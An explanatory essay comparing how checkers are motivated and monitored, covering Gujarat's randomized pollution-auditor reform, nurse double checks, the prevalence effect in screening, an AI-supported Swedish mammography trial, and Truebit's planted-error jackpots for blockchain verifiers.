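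The new scheme's results do not seem to come from better auditors volunteering for it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. When the researchers compared these firms' reports with back-checks, the estimate pointed the same way but was less certain. The firms were evidently able to report honestly, but did so less often when the plant was the customer.

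Pollution also fell. In a survey of 408 plants about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the air result sound stronger than it was.

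The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest audit was a serious threat only to plants far over the limit. When the board's inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

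The estimated average effect also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high.

### When honesty pays the auditor

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out the basic theory for police and other enforcers who might take bribes. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, treat honesty as a choice that has to pay. For an auditor who cares only about money, it pays if

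p × L > g

where p is the chance of exposure, L is what the auditor loses if exposed, and g is the gain from shading the report.

Becker and Stigler proposed two remedies: paying enforcers well and monitoring them, or letting them share in the compensation that victims claim. Gujarat's reform used the first. Good pay raises L, because an auditor who earns more than he could elsewhere loses more when the board strikes him off. But pay has little effect without monitoring, because p is then close to zero.

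For example, suppose an auditor with ten plants is thinking of inventing all the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work costs about 26,000 rupees per plant in travel, sampling and laboratory charges, so inventing the readings saves 260,000. If each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check among the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Assume that one is enough to expose the auditor. Honesty then pays if

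0.89 × L > 260,000

so L has to be more than about 290,000 rupees.

An auditor who falls from the top pay band to the bottom one loses 17,500 rupees per plant, or 175,000 across ten plants, which isn't enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating. If the board also bars the auditor for the following year, the auditor loses the 26,500 per plant that an honest auditor in the top band would have made, or another 265,000. The total loss is then 440,000 and the expected loss about 393,000, which is enough to make honesty more profitable.

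The back-checkers visit only about two of the ten plants, but the penalty applies to the auditor's whole business. If it applied only to the plants they visited, the expected loss would be 20% of 440,000, or 88,000 rupees, and cheating would easily be profitable.

In this example, a bribe of about 13,000 rupees from each plant would make cheating worthwhile for the auditor again, and a plant that feared closure might well offer more. Random assignment helps because the plant can't choose an auditor known to take bribes, or promise to rehire him next year.

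The threat of exclusion also weakens as a job nears its end, because an auditor who expects no further work has no future income to lose. Any penalty then has to come out of current pay. The experiment was meant to last only two years, so the accuracy bonus had an advantage over vague threats about the future.

### What the timing can and can't separate

Three of the four changes began together, and the experiment was too small to test each one separately, so it mainly tests their combined effect. The fourth, accuracy pay, began a year later, and Duflo and colleagues use that delay to look for its separate effect.

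At the start of the first year, auditors under the new rules reported about 0.22 standard deviations more pollution. The bonus had not yet begun, so the combination of random assignment, central pay and back-checks seems to have worked without it. Reported pollution at these plants then drifted downward, as it would if the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group.

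That is suggestive, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors to plants, and the number of firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27. Auditors also saw the accuracy formula applied to their own first-year readings, which must have reminded them that someone was comparing the numbers. Any of these changes might have made reports more honest even if pay had not changed.

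The downward drift is ambiguous too. Plants may have become cleaner during each year, or auditors may have become friendlier with their new clients, in which case a new assignment would raise the readings again. Back-checks could settle this, but the researchers didn't back-check the old-system plants until late in the second year. For the period before that, the comparison between the groups relies on how much pollution auditors reported, not how accurate they were. The bonus probably helped, but the timing can't show how much.

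Duflo and colleagues also report a little evidence, which they call tentative, about the effect of back-checks on their own. Late in the study, auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had previously had no reason to expect one. They did not become more accurate at plants under the new rules, where back-checks were already routine.

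### Who checks the back-checkers?

The results depend on measurements by engineering colleges. The colleges did the back-checks that determined the auditors' bonuses, and mostly the same ones took the samples for the final survey. Nobody in the study systematically repeated their measurements.

The colleges never audited the plants in the study, so they had no clients there to protect. But their ordinary business included auditing Gujarat's most polluting plants, under the same scheme in which the plant hires and pays the auditor. Their behavior in the study is reassuring, because they reported violations often and their readings didn't bunch below the limit.

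If an auditor and a back-checker agreed on a false number, the auditor would appear perfectly accurate, so collusion would be hard to detect from the accuracy scores. In the back-checks late in the second year, air readings were 14.5 percentage points more likely to be within the limits at the reformed plants than at the others. In the final survey some months later, the difference was 0.2 points. Lenient back-checking may explain the change, but plants may also have relaxed once the audits ended, or the two samples may not have been comparable, since the researchers didn't choose the old-system plants for the earlier back-checks entirely at random. Leniency can't explain everything, because auditors under the new rules reported more violations than the others did.

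Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. A third level of checking could be quite small, since repeating one in twenty of the back-checks would mean repeating only 1% of the auditors' readings. The people doing it would also need to be honest, but they would be few enough that the regulator might be able to supervise them directly.

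Regulators can also rely less on visits. Gujarat has since installed instruments that send live readings of particle emissions to the regulator. J-PAL describes a later trial in Surat in which plants with these instruments joined a market for pollution permits. They cut emissions by 20 to 30% relative to plants under ordinary regulation. The instruments remove the auditor's discretion over each reading, but somebody still has to check that nobody tampers with them.

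### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but the High Court did not approve them until January 2015. J-PAL reports that since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither the plant nor an official can choose the auditor. The plant still pays the auditor, but the fee is fixed. The board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020, according to a notice in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020).

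Gujarat dropped the back-checks when it expanded the audit reforms statewide. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials read the audit reports but sent nobody to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the back-checks were dropped because of a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

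This omission is serious because an auditor who is randomly assigned, and so has no need to please a client, can still save money by inventing readings, and an official at a desk may not be able to tell. In the worked example, the 89% chance of exposure came entirely from visits to plants. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports a new measurement of false compliance under the statewide scheme, so their accounts are better evidence that Gujarat adopted part of the reform than that the gains lasted.

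The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat model but had changed nothing as of 2019. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had an existing system of outside auditors to reform.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment and forbid auditors to have a financial interest in a plant or accept gifts from it. They leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. An auditor's listed tasks also include audits assigned by the company itself, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. A new agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating their measurements.

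Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that paying auditors can create. By June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, was promoting mandatory outside audits to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). The state pollution boards would have to act on the auditors' findings, but 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant in March 2025, Mongabay India reports.

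## Double checks by people in hospitals and breast screening

The auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to pass polluting plants. A nurse who checks a colleague's syringe gains nothing from a wrong dose, so hospital double checks come closer to showing how much an honest second checker adds.

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify high-risk drugs, such as opioids and chemotherapy, before a patient receives them. Errors are common enough to justify some precaution. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), cites as background that errors occur in 20 to 25% of doses and that roughly 1 to 4% of those errors cause harm.

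### Two nurses and one dose

Koyama and colleagues found only 13 studies, published up to October 2018, that measured either the effect of double checking or how often nurses did it. They rated three of them as good and concluded that the evidence was too weak to show that a second nurse reduces errors.

The largest randomized trial, from 1992, switched geriatric wards in Australia between single and double checking over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses. Nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when they checked alone and 2.12 when they checked in pairs. The difference is about one error per 1,160 doses, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. They counted errors from charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss most of the errors a bedside observer would see.

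A 2016 trial of 5,238 insulin injections had a worse flaw. The researchers counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group but from chart reviews in the other group, which probably made double checking look better than it was. Even so, the difference in errors between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for some nurses giving many of the injections.

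In a 2018 simulation, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug to see whether 43 pairs of nurses, working under either a single-check or a double-check rule, would catch them. In the double-check group, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-check group. But the double-check group was giving insulin and the single-check group a sedative, midazolam, and nurses may simply be more careful with insulin.

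The best evidence on what nurses do in practice comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020). Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed a double check for 93.5% of them, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the other's answer. These "primed" checks had no detectable effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

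Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion listens to it. More careful nurses may also ask more often, which would produce the same result even if the checks did nothing.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organization, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. The children's hospital data don't contradict this, since 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether such checks work.

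### Why the second nurse adds so little

A nurse checks a dose independently by working it out from the prescription before hearing a colleague's answer. In a primed check, the colleague holds up the syringe and asks, "Five milligrams, right?", and the second nurse then tends to look for reasons to agree. In the 2018 simulation, nurses caught both planted errors more often when they checked independently.

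The problem is starker in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, where 29 errors could still be corrected at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step containing the error and didn't notice it.

A second checker also changes how carefully people check. Each nurse may assume that the other will catch a mistake, and a junior nurse may not want to correct a senior one. This can cancel out the benefit of the extra check, as it can when an engineer relaxes because an AI reviewer has already passed the code. Koyama and colleagues describe an observational study in a British children's hospital where nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time. They double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although that step probably benefits most from being redone independently. In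 *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid administration, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

Two nurses who never influence each other can still miss the same errors, because they work on the same ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the obstacles, lists the lack of a second nurse as well as interruptions, crowding and heavy workloads. The last three, like the end of a long shift, affect both checkers at once. Suppose each nurse misses 10% of errors on quiet shifts and 50% on hectic ones, and half of all errors occur on each kind of shift. Each nurse misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent, 9% of errors would get past the pair. But the pair misses 1% on quiet shifts (10% of 10%) and 25% on hectic ones (50% of 50%), which averages 13%.

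### Rare errors are easier to miss

In most of these jobs, nearly everything the checkers look at is fine. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images for target objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

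Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence for unlikely things, which is often sensible. Let p be the share of items that are faulty, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Let R be how many times likelier the evidence would be if the item were faulty than if it were sound. A checker who wants to minimize expected costs should object when

R > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

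If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, R has to exceed 1 for the checker to object when half the items are faulty, but 99 when 1% are. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, R only has to exceed 1 even when 1% are faulty. A checker may respond to the rarity of faults but not enough to the harm of missing one. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which people were paid more for finding rare targets. The higher reward improved detection, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

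People also search less thoroughly, looking at fewer objects and deciding sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Their attention drifts too, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A checker whose threshold is too high can lower it to miss fewer targets, with more false alarms, but that doesn't help a checker whose attention has drifted.

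The effect seen in laboratory volunteers also occurs among radiologists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the usual work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the images. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed.

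Their false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. That difference could be due to chance, but a change of threshold would produce a difference in the same direction. A clinic also differs from a laboratory in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved, though interruptions might explain some of it.

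Some kinds of fault are much rarer than the overall rate suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Adding checkers in sequence can make this worse, because the more errors the first checker catches, the fewer remain for the second to find. If 20 doses in 1,000 are wrong and the first nurse corrects 14 of them, the second nurse sees only 6 wrong doses in 1,000.

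### Do two readers miss the same targets?

Wolfe and colleagues tested two searchers in a 2007 experiment, which Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. When one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too, and the pair did no better than its better member. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the pairs as working together, so the two searchers may have influenced each other.

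More recent work by Wolfe is more encouraging. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) builds on a finding that people who search for a letter T among Ls miss 5 to 10% of the targets, largely at random. Missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. If the same holds for harder images, a second look should catch most of the misses.

Breast screening provides more realistic evidence. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further review settles disagreements. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. The first reader alone detected 63.7% of the cancers, and the full process detected 73.9% without increasing false alarms. The second reader and the review therefore reduced missed cancers by about 28%.

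The process would have caught about 87% of cancers if the second reader had been equally good and made independent errors, and if the review had never dismissed a real cancer. Part of the gap may come from cancers that were invisible in the original image, since the count of misses includes those that doctors diagnosed up to two years later. A second radiologist is clearly useful, so the nurses' results look more like a problem with how they do the checks than with using two people.

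### False threats in airport baggage

Airports try to counter the prevalence effect by making threats seem less rare. Their "threat image projection" software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who flags it learns that it was a test. Many countries require the software, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. Planted errors solve a measurement problem too, because the airport knows exactly how many there were and can count the misses. (They can also give checkers something to earn, which is how the blockchain system Truebit uses them.)

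Laboratory evidence gives the idea some support. In another part of the 2007 research, volunteers examined 1,000 baggage images, of which 2% contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback only during the bursts. The volunteers missed no more targets in the ordinary images than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe report that in later experiments, airport screeners and cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, did become better at telling targets from harmless items. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

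The appearance of the planted items also matters. In the 2007 experiments, frequent examples of one tool helped people find a rarer tool, but showing a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting familiar fake guns may therefore do little to help screeners find an unusual bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that some projected images look unrealistic, which could reduce their effect.

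Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. They used volunteers and simplified images, 4% of which contained a target. In one arrangement, two people viewed every image. In the other, one person viewed each image and the time saved was spent on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

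One reader with planted targets did about as well as two readers without them, so that result is less discouraging than it sounds. But using one reader may not have saved any work. In the first experiment, volunteers took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear with planted targets, and 13.5 seconds in the two-reader arrangement. None of these experiments measured how many real bombs an airport catches, which would be impractical because real bombs are so rare.

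### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial used AI to show radiologists where cancers were more likely. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the cancers diagnosed between screenings.

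In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Examinations scored 10 made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were told to read the whole case before turning on the marks.

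| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the prevalence effect to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images, where cancers are common, and less suspicious of low-risk ones. They called this a "beneficial bias". It is a form of priming that affects how suspicious radiologists are, but the delayed marks still give them a chance to find the suspicious area without help.

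The radiologists were told to call back every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of that group, so they weren't simply deferring to the software. If they had called back every woman with a high score, false alarms would have risen steeply.

Cancers that appear between screenings are an important test because they include those that the radiologists missed and those that grew quickly. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the counts were only about 82 cancers against 93. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between counts of that size, so the difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of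 detecting a true 12% drop.

The researchers had designed the trial to answer the easier question of whether AI-supported screening was not much worse. They had set the limit at a 20% increase in these cancers, and the result ruled out an increase that large.

The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but the trial hasn't yet shown how many of the women benefited. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening, so many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years without AI. Finding them early may still save lives, since most were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer (cancer that has not invaded nearby tissue) did not increase.

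It also can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of which images got a second reader. A comparison with another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that the way radiologists use the software matters. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI in that trial increased the number of detected cancers by about 4%, compared with 29% in the trial that guided the radiologists' attention. The trials used different software, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the guidance.

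## Truebit and paying verifiers who almost never find an error

Truebit, a system designed for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, plants errors as airports do, but it also pays the people who find them.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger copied across thousands of computers owned by strangers. It can also run programs, such as one that releases a payment when a calculation gives a certain result. Nobody on the network has to trust anybody else, because every computer repeats every calculation. This is safe but very slow. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) wrote in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that the whole network could process no more than a typical smartphone.

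The Truebit proposal was to do large calculations once, off the ledger. A customer posts a task and a fee. One stranger, the solver, does the calculation and posts the answer. Other strangers, the verifiers, may repeat the calculation and object if they get a different result. If nobody objects before a deadline, the ledger accepts the answer. One correct objection is enough to stop a wrong answer, so the system needs at least one verifier to repeat the calculation.

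### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a solver and a verifier disagree about a calculation with a billion steps. The network can't repeat the whole calculation, so they have to find the first step where their results differ.

The solver posts ten hashes of the machine's memory, taken after 100 million steps, 200 million steps and so on. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The verifier compares these with hashes from their own run and names the first one that differs. If that is the one at 400 million, the solver and verifier agree about the memory at 300 million, and the solver posts ten more hashes from between those points. Each round makes the disputed stretch ten times shorter. After nine rounds a single step is left, and they agree about the memory before it but not after it. The solver reveals the few pieces of data that the step uses, and every computer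 on the network runs the step.

A dispute over a calculation of t steps, with c fingerprints per round, takes log t / log c rounds. Anyone who misses a deadline loses the dispute.

Solvers and verifiers put down deposits before they take part. A solver who loses a dispute forfeits the deposit, but at most half of it goes to the verifiers who objected. Otherwise a solver could post a false answer, object to it under another name and get all the money back. To discourage false alarms, a verifier who objects wrongly also loses a deposit, and half of it goes to the solver.

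Under the dispute procedure, whoever has the right answer can win if the calculation always gives the same result, the network carries out the last step correctly, and no two memory states share a fingerprint. But the procedure can correct an error only if someone starts a dispute.

### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) described this problem in the blockchain itself and called it the verifier's dilemma. At the time, Ethereum's computers competed to add new entries to the ledger, and the winner earned money. They were also required to check everyone else's entries without pay. Checking took time away from competing, so a computer's owner had a reason to skip it.

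Ethereum has since replaced the race with a different system, but the temptation to skip checks remains. In *How Much Verifier's Dilemma and Staking Pools Adversely Affect Decentralization of Ethereum*, Homoliak, Hruby and colleagues (2026) put the cost of running a computer that checks everything at about 20% of the rewards it earns, compared with 4% for one that skips the checks. In their simulations, skipping the checks consistently earned more.

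For Truebit's verifiers the arithmetic is simple. Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching an error, and p the chance that an answer is wrong. If a check always finds the error, it earns p × R on average, so checking pays only if

p > C / R

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If a check costs 1 and catching an error pays 1,000, checking is profitable only when more than one answer in 1,000 is wrong. If solvers make one error in 100,000, a check earns 0.01 on average, for a net loss of 0.99. Verifiers who care about money stop checking, and a solver can then cheat safely.

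Fining verifiers for errors they miss helps a little. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023), a verifier loses an amount L if a false answer gets through, so the break-even rate falls to C / (R + L). With a check that costs $1, a reward of $1 million and a fine of $100,000, the break-even rate is about one in 1.1 million. But it never reaches zero, and higher stakes also make solvers more honest, which lowers p again.

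Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that, under three conditions, no choice of rewards and fines creates a stable arrangement in which the solver is always honest and the verifiers always check. The conditions are that verifiers report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. The result holds because, if the solver is always honest, a verifier who reports "success" without checking gives the same report as one who checked, and so gets the same pay and saves the cost.

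### Planted errors and the jackpot

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying verifiers simply for checking, but a verifier could take the money without looking, as Gujarat's auditors could invent readings. They also considered paying only for errors found, but verifiers who almost never find one would have little reason to check. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, a forum summary of Felten's post, compares this to paying police for each crime they solve, in which case "there will be no police". Teutsch and Reitwießner chose to pay for errors and make sure there would always be some to find, an idea they credit to Vitalik Buterin and Vlad Zamfir.

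Truebit's rules occasionally require the solver to post a wrong answer, and a verifier who catches it wins a jackpot. If one answer in 500 is a planted error and the jackpot is 1,000, the same check that earned 0.01 earns 2 on average, twice its cost. Verifiers keep this income even if solvers become perfectly honest. Planting errors also violates a condition of Zhao and colleagues' proof, that honest work always passes.

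The white paper sets the rate at one in 1,000, so a jackpot has to be more than the cost of 1,000 checks. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. This is expensive, but still far cheaper than having thousands of computers repeat the work.

Nobody should know in advance which answers are planted errors. Before taking a task, the solver chooses a secret random number and posts its hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. After calculating, the solver posts the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong. The next block of entries on the ledger supplies a second random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the solver must submit the wrong answer. The solver learns this too late to change either answer, and verifiers learn it only after they have decided whether to object. If the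 error was planted, the solver reveals the right answer, so the customer still gets it.

Deposits also stop people from objecting to everything in the hope of a jackpot. In the example, blind objections would win 2 per task on average, so a wrong objection has to cost slightly more than that.

Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) studied a similar remedy for Ethereum itself in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*. In their simulations, skipping the checks was often the profitable choice, and inserting invalid blocks made skipping less profitable.

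### Splitting the jackpot

Several verifiers may catch the same planted error. Splitting a fixed jackpot equally among them would reward fake identities. With a jackpot of 1,000, two verifiers would get 500 each, but if one of them objected under ten names, that verifier would get 909 and the other 91.

Truebit's jackpot therefore shrinks with every extra objection, but the white paper has two versions of the formula. In its description of the protocol, each of k objectors receives J / 2^(k−1), where J is the full jackpot. In its security analysis, the total paid to all k objectors must not exceed J / 2^(k−1). The difference matters a lot to verifiers. The table uses a jackpot of 1,000 and one planted error in 500, and assumes that everyone who checks finds the error.

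| People checking each task | Each wins (first version) | Average earnings per check | Each wins (second version) | Average earnings per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 250 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.5 | 83 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.25 | 31 | 0.06 |

Under the first version, a verifier gains nothing by using a second name and loses money by adding a third. Under the second version, even a second name loses money. But each payout falls just as much when the other names belong to honest verifiers. If a check costs 1, two verifiers only break even under the first version and lose money under the second. For six people to check every task without a loss, the jackpot would have to be 16,000 under the first version or 96,000 under the second.

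The solver also takes a share. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect solvers to object to their own planted errors, and the protocol pays them for this automatically. If that counts as an objection, the second row of the table applies even when there is only one outside verifier.

The shrinking jackpot also gives an attacker a way to drive verifiers off. The attacker checks tasks honestly until a planted error turns up, then objects to it under a hundred names, which shrinks the jackpot to almost nothing for everyone, including the attacker. After this happens a few times, the other verifiers leave, and the attacker can post a false answer that nobody will check.

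Teutsch and Reitwießner's defense is for verifiers to keep choosing tasks at random, whatever happened to the last jackpot. If honest verifiers make an average of five checks per task, the chance that none of them checks a particular task is below e^−5, or 0.7%. That calculation is correct but assumes that the verifiers stay. The attack works by making them doubt that staying will be profitable. Under the defense, they would instead estimate their income from the number of deposits and tasks.

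### When verifiers can recognize the planted errors

If verifiers could tell planted errors from ordinary answers without doing the calculation, they would collect the jackpots and check nothing else. The value of checking any other answer would fall back to 0.01.

A solver can cause this deliberately by publishing the secret number early to show that no jackpot is available, which leaves verifiers little reason to check the answer. Zack Lawrence pointed out this attack after the white paper's first release. The remedy is to discard the answer, choose a new solver, destroy half of the old solver's deposit and give the other half to whoever reported the leak.

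Sina Habibian and Harley Swick found that a solver with a planted error could make both answers wrong. Verifiers would catch the planted error, but nobody would check the replacement answer, because it carried no jackpot. Under the revised rules, verifiers must say which of the two answers they dispute before they know which one the solver has put forward.

Truebit allows only one solver per task because a second answer could expose a planted error. If two solvers did the same task and only one had a planted error, anybody could see that the answers differed and object to both, losing one deposit but winning the jackpot without calculating anything. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) instead proposes requiring several solvers to each submit an answer, so that none of them can get away with doing nothing. If their answers differ, a dispute follows.

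Planted errors are also easy to recognize if only certain people plant them. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, notes that if deliberate errors came only from computers run by a blockchain's foundation, verifiers might check those computers and ignore the rest.

### What the incentives assume

Truebit's incentives have much weaker support than its dispute procedure. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider possible attacks one at a time and argue that each would lose money. They don't prove that honest checking is the best strategy against every combination of attacks, and outsiders found flaws. They say that the right tax depends partly on "peculiarities of human behavior" and that experiments will have to determine it.

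The analysis assumes that everyone tries to maximize profit and that attackers have limited money. A false answer might earn an attacker far more outside Truebit than any deposit could offset, and the white paper concedes that no penalty can deter all such attacks. The assumption about profit can also be too pessimistic. Landis points out that people do run verifiers without expecting a reward, for example because they use the system heavily and want to know that their own money is safe.

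Truebit also needs a final judge that is always right. Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that Ethereum's computers resolve disputes correctly and never block an objection. This is plausible when a dispute comes down to a single step of arithmetic, which any of them can quickly redo, but harder to justify when it comes down to a question that requires judgment.

Zhao and colleagues try to remove the need for such a judge. They keep the planted items but pay verifiers according to how their reports compare with one another. They prove that honest checking is a verifier's best strategy if the other verifiers are honest, and they show that the scheme can tolerate some dishonest ones.

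### What rollups use

Truebit's dispute procedure is used much more widely than its jackpot. An optimistic rollup is a system that processes transactions off Ethereum, posts the results to it and treats them as correct unless somebody objects, usually within a week. Truebit's claim that its verification game now underlies all optimistic rollups is too strong. Teixeira's *Best of Both Worlds* lists Eclipse, BOB, SOON and MegaETH among the projects that have adopted a newer method, in which the objector settles the dispute with a single zero-knowledge proof, a short certificate that a calculation is correct. This method avoids the verification game's rounds of narrowing, but somebody still has to notice the false result.

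Designers have also tried to make catching errors cheaper. Cartesi's *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* describes a dispute system called Dave. It allows one honest person with a laptop and a refundable deposit of 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to defend a rollup against a much richer attacker, but it can't ensure that such a person exists.

Lee (2025) writes in *Looking for Attention* that current rollups have no mechanism to ensure that validators (the rollup term for verifiers) actually check. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) credits Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, with introducing "attention challenges" for this purpose, but Lee found no concrete design for rollups before his own.

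Mamageishvili and Felten, who work at Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, describe how such a challenge could work. A validator occasionally has to post a reply or lose a deposit, and only someone who has done the calculation can tell when a reply is due. The break-even rule now applies to tests instead of errors. If a check costs 1 and the validator stands to lose 1,000 in pay and deposit by missing a reply, checking is worthwhile only if replies are due more than once in 1,000 results. Unlike Truebit's method, this requires no false answers.

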